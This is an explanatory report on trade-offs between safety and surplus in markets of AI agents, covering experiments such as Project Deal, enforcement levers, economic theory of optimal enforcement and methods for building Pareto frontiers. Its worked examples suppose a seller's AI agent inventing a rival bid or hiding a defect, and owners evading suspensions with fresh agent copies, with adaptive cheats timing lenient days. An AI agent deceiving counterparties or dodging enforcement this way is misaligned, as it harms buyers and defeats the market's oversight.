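# Safety and surplus in governed markets of AI agents: what stricter enforcement costs, and how to read the trade-off

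## Markets of AI agents, and what their rules are meant to protect

In a market of AI agents, software negotiates and concludes trades on behalf of people or firms. Most of these agents are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and plans the next step. If the buyer and the seller both use an agent, the two programs can settle a price and close the deal with nobody watching.

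Markets of AI agents, like other markets, need rules because sellers misdescribe goods, buyers fail to pay, and a deal that suits both sides can hurt somebody else. Audits, fines, taxes and suspensions can prevent some of these problems, but they cost money to run and sometimes stop trades that would have left everyone better off.

### A folding bike, and agent trading in late 2026

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of AI agents that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without human intervention. In one negotiation, the buyer wanted a bike of any sort, and the seller had a folding bike that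 was about ten years old and needed repair. The seller's agent asked for around $75, the buyer's agent offered $55 and then accepted a counteroffer of $65. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the version whose deals the staff later carried out with real goods, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

AI agents were still buying very little in ordinary commerce by the end of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, relays a New York Times figure from the payment company Stripe that agents placed $20 million of orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the peak of the American shopping year. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same days of 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts autonomous agents below 1%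 of transactions, although AI-driven traffic to American retail sites had risen 91% in a year. Growth was very fast, but from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) shows 197 times as many agent orders across the fraud-prevention company's merchant network as in the 2025 peak season.

The agents were also not very good at shopping. In the autumn of 2026 the card company Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and that only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them.

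All of these figures concern agents buying from shops. Agents dealing with other agents were rarer still. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They found that organisations seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, though consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

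In November of the same autumn, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay by card without seeing the card details, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Retailers disagreed about whether to admit such agents at all. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents.

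### What a trade is worth, and to whom

Judging whether a rule like Amazon's does more good than harm requires a way to measure both. In a single trade, for example, the buyer values the good at 10, the most they would pay for it, and supplying it costs the seller 6. They agree on a price of 8, and the trade causes damage of 1 to a third party.

The buyer gains 10 − 8 = 2 and the seller gains 8 − 6 = 2, for a total of 4. This total is the **surplus**, the gains from trade to all buyers and sellers, not counting harm to outsiders. The price does not affect the surplus. At a price of 9, the buyer would gain 1 and the seller 3, which still adds up to 4.

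The damage of 1 is **outside harm**, which economists call an externality. It falls on people outside the trade, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to consider it. Subtracting it leaves 3.

A payment from one party to another is a **transfer**, and it is not in itself a loss to society. If the government taxes this trade at 1, the buyer and seller have 3 to share, the treasury has 1, and the total is still 4. But a tax of 5 exceeds everything the two could gain, so they do not trade, the treasury collects nothing, and society gives up a surplus of 4 to avoid a harm of 1.

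Enforcing the rules uses staff time and computing power, so **net welfare** is surplus minus outside harm and minus the cost of enforcement, each counted once. If checking the trade costs 0.5, its net welfare is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Project Deal contains a clear example of a transfer. In another run of the market, a smaller and weaker Claude model represented the owner of the folding bike, and the same bike went to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65. The lower price shifted $27 from the seller to the buyer and left the surplus unchanged. The difference still matters because people care about who gets what, but a measure of total welfare does not capture it. The participants in this experiment barely noticed it either. On a seven-point scale with fair deals in the middle, they rated deals by the stronger model at 4.05 on average and deals by the weaker one at 4.06.

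Cheating is harder to count, because part of what the victim loses goes to the cheat and part of it disappears. If the seller's agent invents a rival bid and pushes the price from 8 to 9, the lie moves 1 from the buyer to the seller, and the good still goes to someone who values it at 10. If the agent instead hides a defect, and the buyer pays 8 for a good worth only 5 to them, the buyer loses 3. The good cost 6 to supply, so 2 of that loss is the seller's profit. The remaining 1 goes to nobody, because the good cost more to supply than it is worth to the buyer.

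| Trade | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Surplus | Outside harm | Net welfare, before enforcement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, price 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Invented rival bid, price 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hidden defect, price 8 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer is a party to the trade, so the surplus of −1 already includes the buyer's loss of 3 from the defect. An analyst can easily count that loss again as "harm" and overstate what enforcement achieves. An analyst can also understate it by leaving out the honest trades that cheating prevents. Buyers who expect defects spend effort on checking or stay away, and each honest trade that doesn't happen as a result reduces surplus by 3. These missing trades leave no victim to complain and no record to inspect, and they may well be the larger part of the loss from cheating.

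### The levers

An enforcement lever is one adjustable rule, and its stringency is how strictly it is set. Seven kinds of lever matter most in markets of agents.

- Audit: the market's operator inspects a share of the trades, and a cheat's risk of discovery rises with that share.
- Fine: a trader who breaks a rule pays a penalty, which makes cheating unprofitable once the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the gain.
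- Transaction tax: every trade, honest or not, carries a charge, and trades whose gains are smaller than the charge stop happening.
- Suspension or circuit breaker: a suspension shuts one trader out for a time, and a circuit breaker halts the whole market when prices or volumes pass a set limit.
- Reputation score: traders can see one another's records and avoid those with bad ones, or demand better terms from them.
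- Deposit or escrow: a trader puts up money in advance and forfeits it for breaking a rule, or a third party holds the buyer's payment until the good arrives.
- Mediation: a neutral party, human or software, helps the two sides settle a dispute or reach terms.

Policy tools differ in what they use up. Fines and taxes transfer money and lower surplus only through the trades they discourage. Audits and mediation use labour and computing power whether or not they find anything wrong. A suspension takes almost no resources to impose, but the market loses every good trade the suspended agent would have made. Deposits tie up money, which is hardest on small traders.

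Some of these levers already exist in rough form. ChatGPT Wallet runs a security check on every purchase, which amounts to an audit rate of 100%. Amazon's block on outside agents works like a permanent suspension of all of them, so it prevents both the harm they might do on the site and the purchases they might make there.

### Why govern the whole market

An alternative is to make each agent safe instead of regulating the market. An honest and competent agent will not hide defects, and if all agents were like that, a market would have little need for rules.

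Reid and colleagues give three reasons why this is not enough. Some failures arise only when agents interact. Some have no single culprit, because the system as a whole behaves in a way that none of its members does. And an error that would stay contained in one agent can spread when other agents accept it as valid input. They also describe where rules designed for people stop working. Agents act faster than a supervisor can step in. Many copies of one agent share the same flaw, so they can all fail at once. Dismissal and liability do not deter an agent whose identity may last only hours.

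Suspending an agent achieves little if its owner can start a fresh copy under a new name, and the owner can escape a bad reputation score the same way. Suspensions and reputation scores therefore both need a registry that ties each agent to a person or firm responsible for it. A deposit depends less on a registry, because the market operator already holds the money.

Who can use these levers, if anyone, depends on who governs the market. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a single organisation runs every agent and can impose whatever rules it likes. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, and the platform can audit, fine and exclude participants. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, which has no central authority, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. Much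 of the list above assumes a shared platform.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious proposal. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The paper describes such an economy by its origin (designed or accidental) and its permeability, meaning how much it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a change of course, a large and highly permeable sandbox economy will emerge by accident.

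Tomašev and colleagues worry about contagion. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that they attribute to automated trading algorithms reacting to one another. A similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the ordinary economy, which in the terms used above would be outside harm on a very large scale. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to intervene in time, so they want the guardrails in place beforehand. One of their ideas is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money, so that a panic inside the sandbox is less likely to spread beyond it.

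They also see a benefit in these markets. In one of their examples, two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The agent whose user cares more about it pays the other agent to give way, and the agent that yields can spend the payment on something its own user wants more. Both users end up better off, and this gain is surplus. People rarely bother to negotiate for this kind of surplus themselves, and a tax or a delay on each small bargain could easily wipe it out.

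The argument for governing these markets now rests on how hard the rules would be to change later. A crash among agents would hurt very few people at present, because their purchases are a fraction of a percent of retail payments, and strict rules could prevent useful trades that nobody has yet thought of. The flash crash is also only an analogy, since agents that book hotels differ in many ways from algorithms that trade shares. But no single actor controls permeability, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, and reducing it requires many parties to agree. Anthropic also concluded after its own experiment that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

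Both proposals describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a perfectly sealed sandbox would be useless. Reid and colleagues note that firms that tightly script their customer-facing agents gain control but lose some of the agents' ability to solve problems, and they leave each organisation to weigh the controls against the cost and the stakes. OpenAI's advice to merchants addresses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Websites have to avoid accidentally blocking agents, and fraud filters have to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. A false positive is a harmless trade or an honest trader that enforcement blocks or punishes.

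With the values in the table, a single false positive can determine whether stricter enforcement raises or lowers welfare. If an operator tightens its rules, it might stop four more sales of defective goods and mistakenly block three more honest trades. The four bad sales would have reduced welfare by 8, and the three honest trades would have added 9. Cheating and outside harm both fall, but so does net welfare, by 1, even before counting the cost of the extra checks. Net welfare would instead have risen by 2 if the operator had blocked only two honest trades, or if it had blocked three but the market's improved reputation had brought in one honest trade from a buyer who used to stay away. Real operators rarely know these quantities in advance, and the net effect can differ between enforcement levers and between markets.

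## Theory: when stricter enforcement lowers surplus and when it raises it

Since the late 1960s, economists have studied how strictly to enforce rules, mostly for crime, tax and pollution. Their basic answer is that enforcement should get stricter until the next step would cost as much as the harm it prevents. This is harder to apply than to state, because some of the costs are easy to miss.

### How much enforcement is worth paying for

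*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) asked how many offences a society should allow and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Becker added up the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. The best policy sets the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment to minimize this total. A society could nearly eliminate offences by making conviction almost certain, but the last few inspectors would cost more than the damage they prevented. The total also depends on the form of punishment, because a fine is a transfer that costs society almost nothing, while prison hurts the prisoner and costs the taxpayer.

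In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, which dates from 1970, Stigler (1974) turned this into a rule for an enforcement agency: minimise the sum of damage and enforcement costs. One of his examples is the US Secret Service, which reported that the public lost about $1.7 million to counterfeit money in fiscal 1967. Stigler guessed that the Service spent about half of its $17 million budget, or $8.5 million, on suppressing counterfeiters. Comparing these two figures doesn't show whether the spending was wasteful, because far more counterfeit money might circulate if the Service stopped. The Service needed to know whether one more dollar of spending would cut the loss by a dollar. Counts of activity don't show that either, whether they are the 12,625 plants the Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting for truthful labelling of furs and textiles or the number of agents a marketplace suspended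 last month.

An enforcer has to weigh three costs against the harm prevented. The first is the surplus from good trades that the rule blocks. The second is the resources that enforcement uses up, in which Stigler includes what regulated firms spend on compliance and what innocent people spend defending themselves. The third is the surplus lost when honest traders leave because they fear punishment by mistake. An enforcement agency's budget shows only part of the second cost, and Stigler complained that agencies don't fully take into account the costs they impose on others.

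Becker and Stigler disagreed about whether an offender's gain should count. Becker subtracted it from the harm, which is also how it is treated when calculating surplus. Stigler objected that society has already declared such gains illicit, and he saw little evidence that society values them. The choice can determine whether stricter enforcement raises or lowers welfare. In the earlier example, an operator stops four sales of defective goods and mistakenly blocks three honest trades. Net welfare falls by 1 if the cheat's profit of 2 on each defective sale counts. If that profit is excluded, each defective sale does damage of 4 instead of 2, and the same tightening raises welfare by 7.

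### A screening rule

Suppose a market operator screens 100 possible trades. Each trade has a chance *p* of being good, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A good trade gives the two parties a total gain of 2. A bad one gives them a total loss of 1 and outsiders a loss of 2. The operator knows *p* for every trade and blocks any trade whose *p* is below a cut-off *t*, so a higher *t* means stricter enforcement.

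The parties expect to gain 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from a trade. If they also know *p*, they make only the trades with *p* above 1/3, so a cut-off below 1/3 changes nothing. Outsiders expect to lose 2(1 − *p*). Over all trades with *p* between *t* and 1, the total surplus is 50(1 − *t*)(1 + 3*t*) and the total harm is 100(1 − *t*)².

| Cut-off *t* | Trades made | Surplus | Outside harm | Surplus minus harm |
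|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the traders' own choice) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 56 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the cut-off from 1/3 to 0.6 blocks about 27 trades that the parties wanted to make, roughly 12 of which would have turned out well. The move is still worthwhile, because it gives up 10.7 of surplus and prevents 28.4 of harm. Going on to 0.8 is not worthwhile, because it gives up 22 of surplus to prevent 12 of harm. It blocks 14 good trades to stop 6 bad ones. It would still look impressive in a safety report, because it cuts harm by three quarters, from 16 to 4.

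The exchange rate shows where tightening stops paying. Raising the cut-off very slightly blocks only trades whose chance of being good is just about *t*. Each of these would have given the parties 3*t* − 1 and cost outsiders 2(1 − *t*), so the surplus given up per unit of harm avoided is

(3*t* − 1) / (2(1 − *t*)).

The rate is zero at *t* = 1/3, because the first trades lost are worth nothing to the parties. It rises to 0.5 at a cut-off of 0.5 and exactly 1 at 0.6. Above 0.6, each further step loses more surplus than the harm it prevents, which is the definition of over-tightening. The rate then climbs quickly, to 3.5 at 0.8 and 8.5 at 0.9.

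These figures leave out the cost of enforcement. If every refusal costs the operator 0.5, for example to handle the complaint, blocking a trade is worthwhile only when the trade would have done net damage of more than 0.5. The best cut-off then drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) make a similar argument for fines in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary. As enforcement approaches perfect deterrence, the last people it deters are those whose gain almost equals the harm they would do. Society loses almost nothing by letting them go ahead, and catching fewer offenders saves money, so the best policy tolerates some harmful acts that perfect enforcement would prevent.

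An operator seldom knows *p*, but with the right fine it doesn't need to, as long as the traders know *p* and the operator never fines anyone by mistake. In Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula, the best fine for a fixed chance of detection is the harm divided by that chance. In the screening example, a bad trade does outside harm of 2. If the operator detects half of all bad trades and fines the parties 4 for each one it detects, they expect to pay 2 per bad trade. Their expected gain becomes 5*p* − 3, so they choose not to trade when *p* is below 0.6.

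### Fines that fall on honest traders

The formula also suggests that an enforcer can save money by inspecting less often and raising the fine. Offenders who care only about their average outcome respond to the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, so halving the number of inspections and doubling the fine deters just as many of them. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a huge fine.

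There are several reasons to limit the severity of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell point out that even a small chance of ruin makes people who dislike risk worse off. Stigler worried that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Becker's model also leaves out innocent people who are punished by mistake, as *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) notes.

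Fines have an upper limit if the operator sometimes fines honest traders by mistake. Suppose a cheat gains *b* from a dishonest trade, and the operator catches the cheat with probability *d*. A fine *F* deters the cheat if the expected fine, *dF*, exceeds *b*, so *F* has to be above *b*/*d*. An honest trader gains *g* from a trade, and the operator wrongly fines that trader with probability *f*. The honest trader leaves if the expected fine, *fF*, exceeds *g*, so *F* has to stay below *g*/*f*.

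With *b* = 3, *d* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *f* = 0.05, the lower limit is 6 and the upper limit is 20. Any fine between them stops the cheat and keeps the honest trader. If the operator's mistakes become four times as common, so that *f* = 0.2, the upper limit falls to 5 and no fine does both. A fine of 5.5 would be the worst choice, because it drives out honest traders while cheats still find it worthwhile to trade.

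A workable fine exists only if *f*/*d* is smaller than *g*/*b*. In this example, wrongful fines have to be less than a third as likely as correct ones. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the fine, so an operator with poor detection needs better evidence and can't solve the problem by changing the penalty.

Wrongful fines also make cheating more attractive, as Stigler observed and Polinsky and Shavell show formally, because honesty then gives less protection against being fined. A trader who can choose between honesty and cheating compares *g* − *fF* with *b* − *dF*, and prefers honesty only if *F* is above (*b* − *g*)/(*d* − *f*). This threshold is about 4.4 with the first set of numbers and about 6.7 with the higher error rate.

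The audit rate has the same two limits as the fine. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a firm such as a lender that scores applicants, some of whom can fake part of their application. Audits catch fakers and sometimes flag honest applicants. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.4, an applicant who is caught ends up 4 worse off than one who is accepted, and audits flag honest applicants half as often as fakers. The model's equations then give these results:

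- With no audits, every unqualified applicant fakes and gets in, and 50% of the firm's decisions are correct.
- At an audit rate of 15%, faking stops paying and about 96% of decisions are correct.
- Between 15% and 50%, extra audits have nobody left to deter and only flag more honest applicants, which brings accuracy down to 87.5%.
- Above 50%, qualified applicants stop applying and accuracy falls back to 50%.

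The best audit rate is therefore the lowest one that stops the faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove this for their simple case, provided that deterring the fakers is worth more than the errors it causes. Their model is more favorable than the fine example in one respect. Faking costs something, so a faker gains less from acceptance than an honest applicant does, and there is always some gap between the two limits. But a seller of defective goods may well earn more per sale than an honest one, and then the gap can close.

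They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and very few audits, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less. When the model uses a specific formula for the harm, the planner responds to more profitable cheating by auditing more often, without changing the penalty. A private marketplace for agents would have the firm's incentives, at least until it lost enough wrongly punished traders to hurt its revenue.

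### When buyers cannot judge quality

In the screening example, the parties know how likely each trade is to go well. If they don't, every trade looks average to them, with a 0.5 chance of going well and an expected gain of 0.5, so they make all 100. Surplus is 50 and outside harm is 100. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 1/3 increases surplus to 66.7 and reduces harm to 44.4. Both improve because the operator blocks trades that the parties would have refused if they had known each trade's chance of going well.

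Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a more extreme case, in which ignorance destroys the whole market for used cars. Owners know the quality of their cars, which is spread evenly from 0 to 2, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should change hands.

No cars are sold. At a price of 1, for example, only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. A lower price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average quality falls with the price. At any price *P*, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75*P* to a buyer. The surplus is therefore zero. If everyone could see quality and the buyers had enough money, 100 cars would be sold and the surplus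 would be 50.

Akerlof therefore includes in the cost of dishonesty both what customers lose to cheats and the legitimate business that dishonesty drives out of existence.

A minimum standard could revive the market. Suppose an inspector reliably keeps out all cars with quality below *m*, and buyers bid the price up to the most they will pay. The cars on sale range in quality from *m* to the price *P*, and the average one is worth 0.75(*m* + *P*) to a buyer, so buyers accept any price up to 3*m*. A standard of 1/3 supports a price of 1, at which a third of the cars sell and the surplus is about 11. A standard of 2/3 supports a price of 2, at which even the owner of the best car will sell, and the surplus rises to 44. All owners of permitted cars are then selling, so a stricter standard only excludes more cars, and at *m* = 1 the surplus falls to 37.5.

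So making enforcement stricter raises surplus at first and lowers it later. Whether enforcement can raise surplus in a real market depends on what buyers can find out for themselves and on whether the enforcer can judge quality better than they can, at a reasonable cost. An inspector who guessed would exclude good cars along with bad ones and leave average quality about the same. Enforcement against collusion between sellers may also raise surplus, because artificially high prices do harm by reducing trade.

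Akerlof thought that government intervention could sometimes make everyone better off in such markets, and that private institutions might arise to do the same. But these institutions tend to concentrate power, which has bad effects of its own.

### A frontier of institutions

In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) include the abuse of power in the trade-off by comparing institutions on two kinds of social loss. "Disorder" is the loss private people cause one another, for example through theft, fraud, broken agreements and monopoly pricing. "Dictatorship" is the loss the state and its officials cause, for example by seizing property, demanding bribes or helping established firms keep out competitors. A state with more power to control disorder also has more power that its officials can abuse.

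Their institutional possibilities frontier plots the loss from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and the loss from disorder on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve is an institution with the least disorder possible for that amount of dictatorship. The curve normally slopes down and flattens out, because each increase in state power removes less disorder than the last. Both losses are in the same units, so a downward 45-degree line joins points with the same total loss, and the best institution is at the point where such a line just touches the curve.

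The screening example has the same geometry. Measured from the traders' own choice, lost surplus and remaining harm total 44.4 at a cut-off of 1/3, 26.7 at 0.6 and 36.7 at 0.8. The total is smallest at 0.6, where the exchange rate is 1.

Djankov and colleagues place four ways of controlling business along the curve, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. In the sale of shares, for example, a society can rely on companies' need for a good reputation, let cheated investors sue, have a regulator inspect the books, or sell all shares through the state. The rough equivalents in a market of AI agents are reputation scores, claims for compensation, audits by the platform, and a single organisation that runs every agent. A platform that also sells its own goods might use suspensions to shut out its rivals' agents, which would be a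 loss from "dictatorship" even though no state is involved.

Some policies are worse on both counts. Djankov and colleagues mention price controls, which let officials play favourites and also lead to queues and bribery. Societies also differ in how good their options are. They argue that Sweden could do tolerably well with either very little regulation or a great deal, while property would remain insecure in Albania even under the best balance available there. They call the position of the curve "civic capital". In a market of agents, a reliable registry of who is responsible for each agent would probably improve the whole curve, because audits, fines and reputation scores would all work better.

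The framework helps order the options, but it provides no numbers. Fraud and the abuse of official power are very difficult to measure in the same units, and Djankov and colleagues say the curve need not have the tidy shape they assume.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a little enforcement increases harm, because a rule for one company changes what another company does. Both frontiers, by contrast, suggest that a little enforcement should reduce harm at least slightly. The paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

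The model has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and invests in its safety. A specialist then adapts the system to a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, and can make it safer before selling it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each pays for its own investment, and the cost grows with the square of the amount invested. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either player or for both.

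The March 2025 version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes a simple case in which safety is the only quality that matters and all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. If the two players always split the revenue equally, the equations give these outcomes:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
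| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38, specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1, specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for developer, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each player invests 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator then sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the developer stops investing, because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever happens. The specialist makes all the investment, earns almost no profit and has no reason to go above the minimum. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) suggests that in practice a developer might cut back on independent safety audits.

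With these numbers, a minimum set only for the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the developer earns more by investing as it did before the rule. Above 0.5 safety rises with the minimum, until at 2 the developer can no longer make a profit and the product disappears. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of minimums lowers safety in this game for any division of revenue that leaves both players a share. In the fuller version of the model, where the players also invest in performance, they find that regulation backfires this way across a broad class of games. This doesn't happen when the regulator targets only the developer.

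The rule in the last row of the table raises safety and makes both companies better off. They would have liked to agree on these investments themselves, but the specialist moves last and would have gone back on the deal. A binding minimum for both companies prevents that. A strict rule for the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, and total gains are 0.41 instead of 0.50.

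The result depends on several assumptions. "Weak" refers to a low minimum that the regulator enforces strictly, so the model doesn't apply to rules that companies ignore. There is only one developer, so a dissatisfied specialist can't switch to a competitor. Both players know the rule in advance and predict each other's response correctly. The specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out, which is doubtful if some safety problems can only be fixed while the general-purpose system is being built. Because the model includes no third parties, it measures safety and profit, but a regulator can't use it to decide how much safety is worth its cost.

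## How a safety and welfare frontier is built

In the screening example, the operator could calculate the exchange rate between surplus and harm with a formula because it knew each trade's chance of going well. Real operators have no such formula, so they have to try out policies, usually in a simulation, and measure the harm and surplus under each one.

One policy **dominates** another if it matches or beats it on both harm and surplus, and beats it on at least one. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of policies that no other policy in the comparison dominates. Suppose an operator simulates six combinations of audit rate and fine and gets these averages:

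| Policy | Outside harm | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40 | 100 |
| P2 | 30 | 96 |
| P3 | 28 | 80 |
| P4 | 20 | 82 |
| P5 | 10 | 70 |
| P6 | 8 | 40 |

P4 causes less harm than P3 and yields more surplus, so it dominates P3. Nothing dominates P1, P2, P4, P5 or P6, so these five form the frontier. Along the frontier from P6 to P1, every gain in surplus comes with more harm.

### Choosing the measures and the levers

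The two measures don't need the same units, so a frontier can plot dollars of surplus against a count of privacy leaks. Djankov and colleagues, by contrast, had to put disorder and dictatorship on one scale to look for the lowest total loss. The two measures must not overlap, so a cheated buyer's loss counts only in surplus. Neither measure includes the cost of enforcement, which the operator should either subtract from surplus before plotting or record as a third measure.

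An analyst can't establish dominance without data on every measure. *PACE* (2026) examines 474 comparisons between teams of language-model agents and simpler baselines. The team was no more accurate than the baseline in about three quarters of them, but a baseline dominates only if it also costs no more. Most of the underlying data didn't include a cost for each side, and *PACE* could verify dominance on both accuracy and cost in only 51 comparisons, or 11%.

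The levers should range from no enforcement to enforcement that stops nearly all trade, because a frontier can only include policies that somebody has tested. Five levers with five settings each make 3,125 combinations, and running each combination 100 times takes 312,500 simulated markets. That may be affordable with **scripted agents**, which follow fixed rules regardless of enforcement, but it is much less affordable with language models, which cost money every time they act.

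*Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the similar problem of choosing which language model should do each job in a workflow, such as planning or checking, when there are up to 1,681 possible assignments. Its search method accounts for the fact that assignments that are expensive to use are also expensive to test. Across eight benchmarks, the search found most of the quality-cost frontier at 30% of the cost of testing every assignment.

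### Running, averaging and comparing

Each setting needs many runs, because traders and language models behave partly at random. Testing every policy on the same simulated buyers and sellers removes some of this noise from the comparison.

**Adaptive agents**, which change their behaviour in response to enforcement, also need time to adjust before measurement starts. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated workers who chose their hours in response to taxes, with language models playing both the workers and the tax planner. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps and 90% when it changed them every 128 steps, although the 128-step runs were also longer overall. Adaptation can also change the shape of the frontier. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the frontier was smoother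 when the agents could learn.

A frontier should compare the average results of each policy. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) reports a simulation of 80 agents influenced by messages that a language model designed. It measured how much the agents cooperated and how much autonomy they kept, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Average cooperation and autonomy were 0.770 and 0.985 under full governance, 0.802 and 0.960 with simple filtering of the messages, and 0.873 and 0.867 with no governance. None of the three dominates another, because the regimes with more cooperation have less autonomy. The paper nevertheless concludes that governance dominates the trade-off, because 59 of the 100 ungoverned time steps were worse than some governed time step. But anyone who chooses a policy gets all of its time steps, not only the best ones, so the averages are what should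 be compared, and on the averages all three regimes belong on the frontier.

### Weighted sums

An analyst can compare every pair of policies when there are only six, but needs a way to search for the frontier when there are thousands or when policy settings vary continuously.

The simplest method gives each policy the score *S* − *wH*, where *S* is surplus, *H* is harm and *w* is the weight on harm. The analyst finds the policy with the highest score, then repeats this with different weights. In the example, P1 scores highest when *w* is below 0.4, P2 between 0.4 and 1.3, P5 between 1.3 and 15, and P6 above 15.

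P4 does not have the highest score at any weight. A policy that applied P2 half of the time and P5 the other half would have an average harm of (30 + 10)/2 = 20 and an average surplus of (96 + 70)/2 = 83. P4 has the same harm but a surplus of only 82, so the mix scores 1 point more than P4 at every weight. The mix's score is the average of P2's and P5's scores, so at least one of those two must also score higher than P4. P4 comes closest to the highest score at a weight of 1.3, where P2 and P5 both score 57 and P4 scores 56.

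On a graph, P4 lies in a dent in the frontier, just below the straight line from P2 to P5, so trying more weights won't find it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) makes this point about the design of mechanical structures, where engineers often use weighted sums.

Omitting P4 matters to an operator who can't put a price on harm or has to keep it below a fixed ceiling. If harm and surplus are both measured in dollars, the right weight is 1 and the score is net welfare before enforcement costs. P2 is then the best policy, scoring 66 to P4's 62, so the operator loses nothing by overlooking P4.

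### A limit on harm

The second standard method, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces to work from 1971, is to set a limit on harm and choose the policy with the most surplus within that limit. A limit of 20 rules out P1, P2 and P3. P4 has the highest surplus of the remaining three policies, so this method selects it, although no weighted sum does.

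This holds only if the operator can't mix policies. If the operator can alternate between P2 and P5 and only average harm counts, doing so meets the limit with a surplus of 83 and beats P4. In practice, the limit may apply every day, and P2 would break it on half the days. Adaptive cheats might also learn to wait for the lenient days, which would push average harm above 20.

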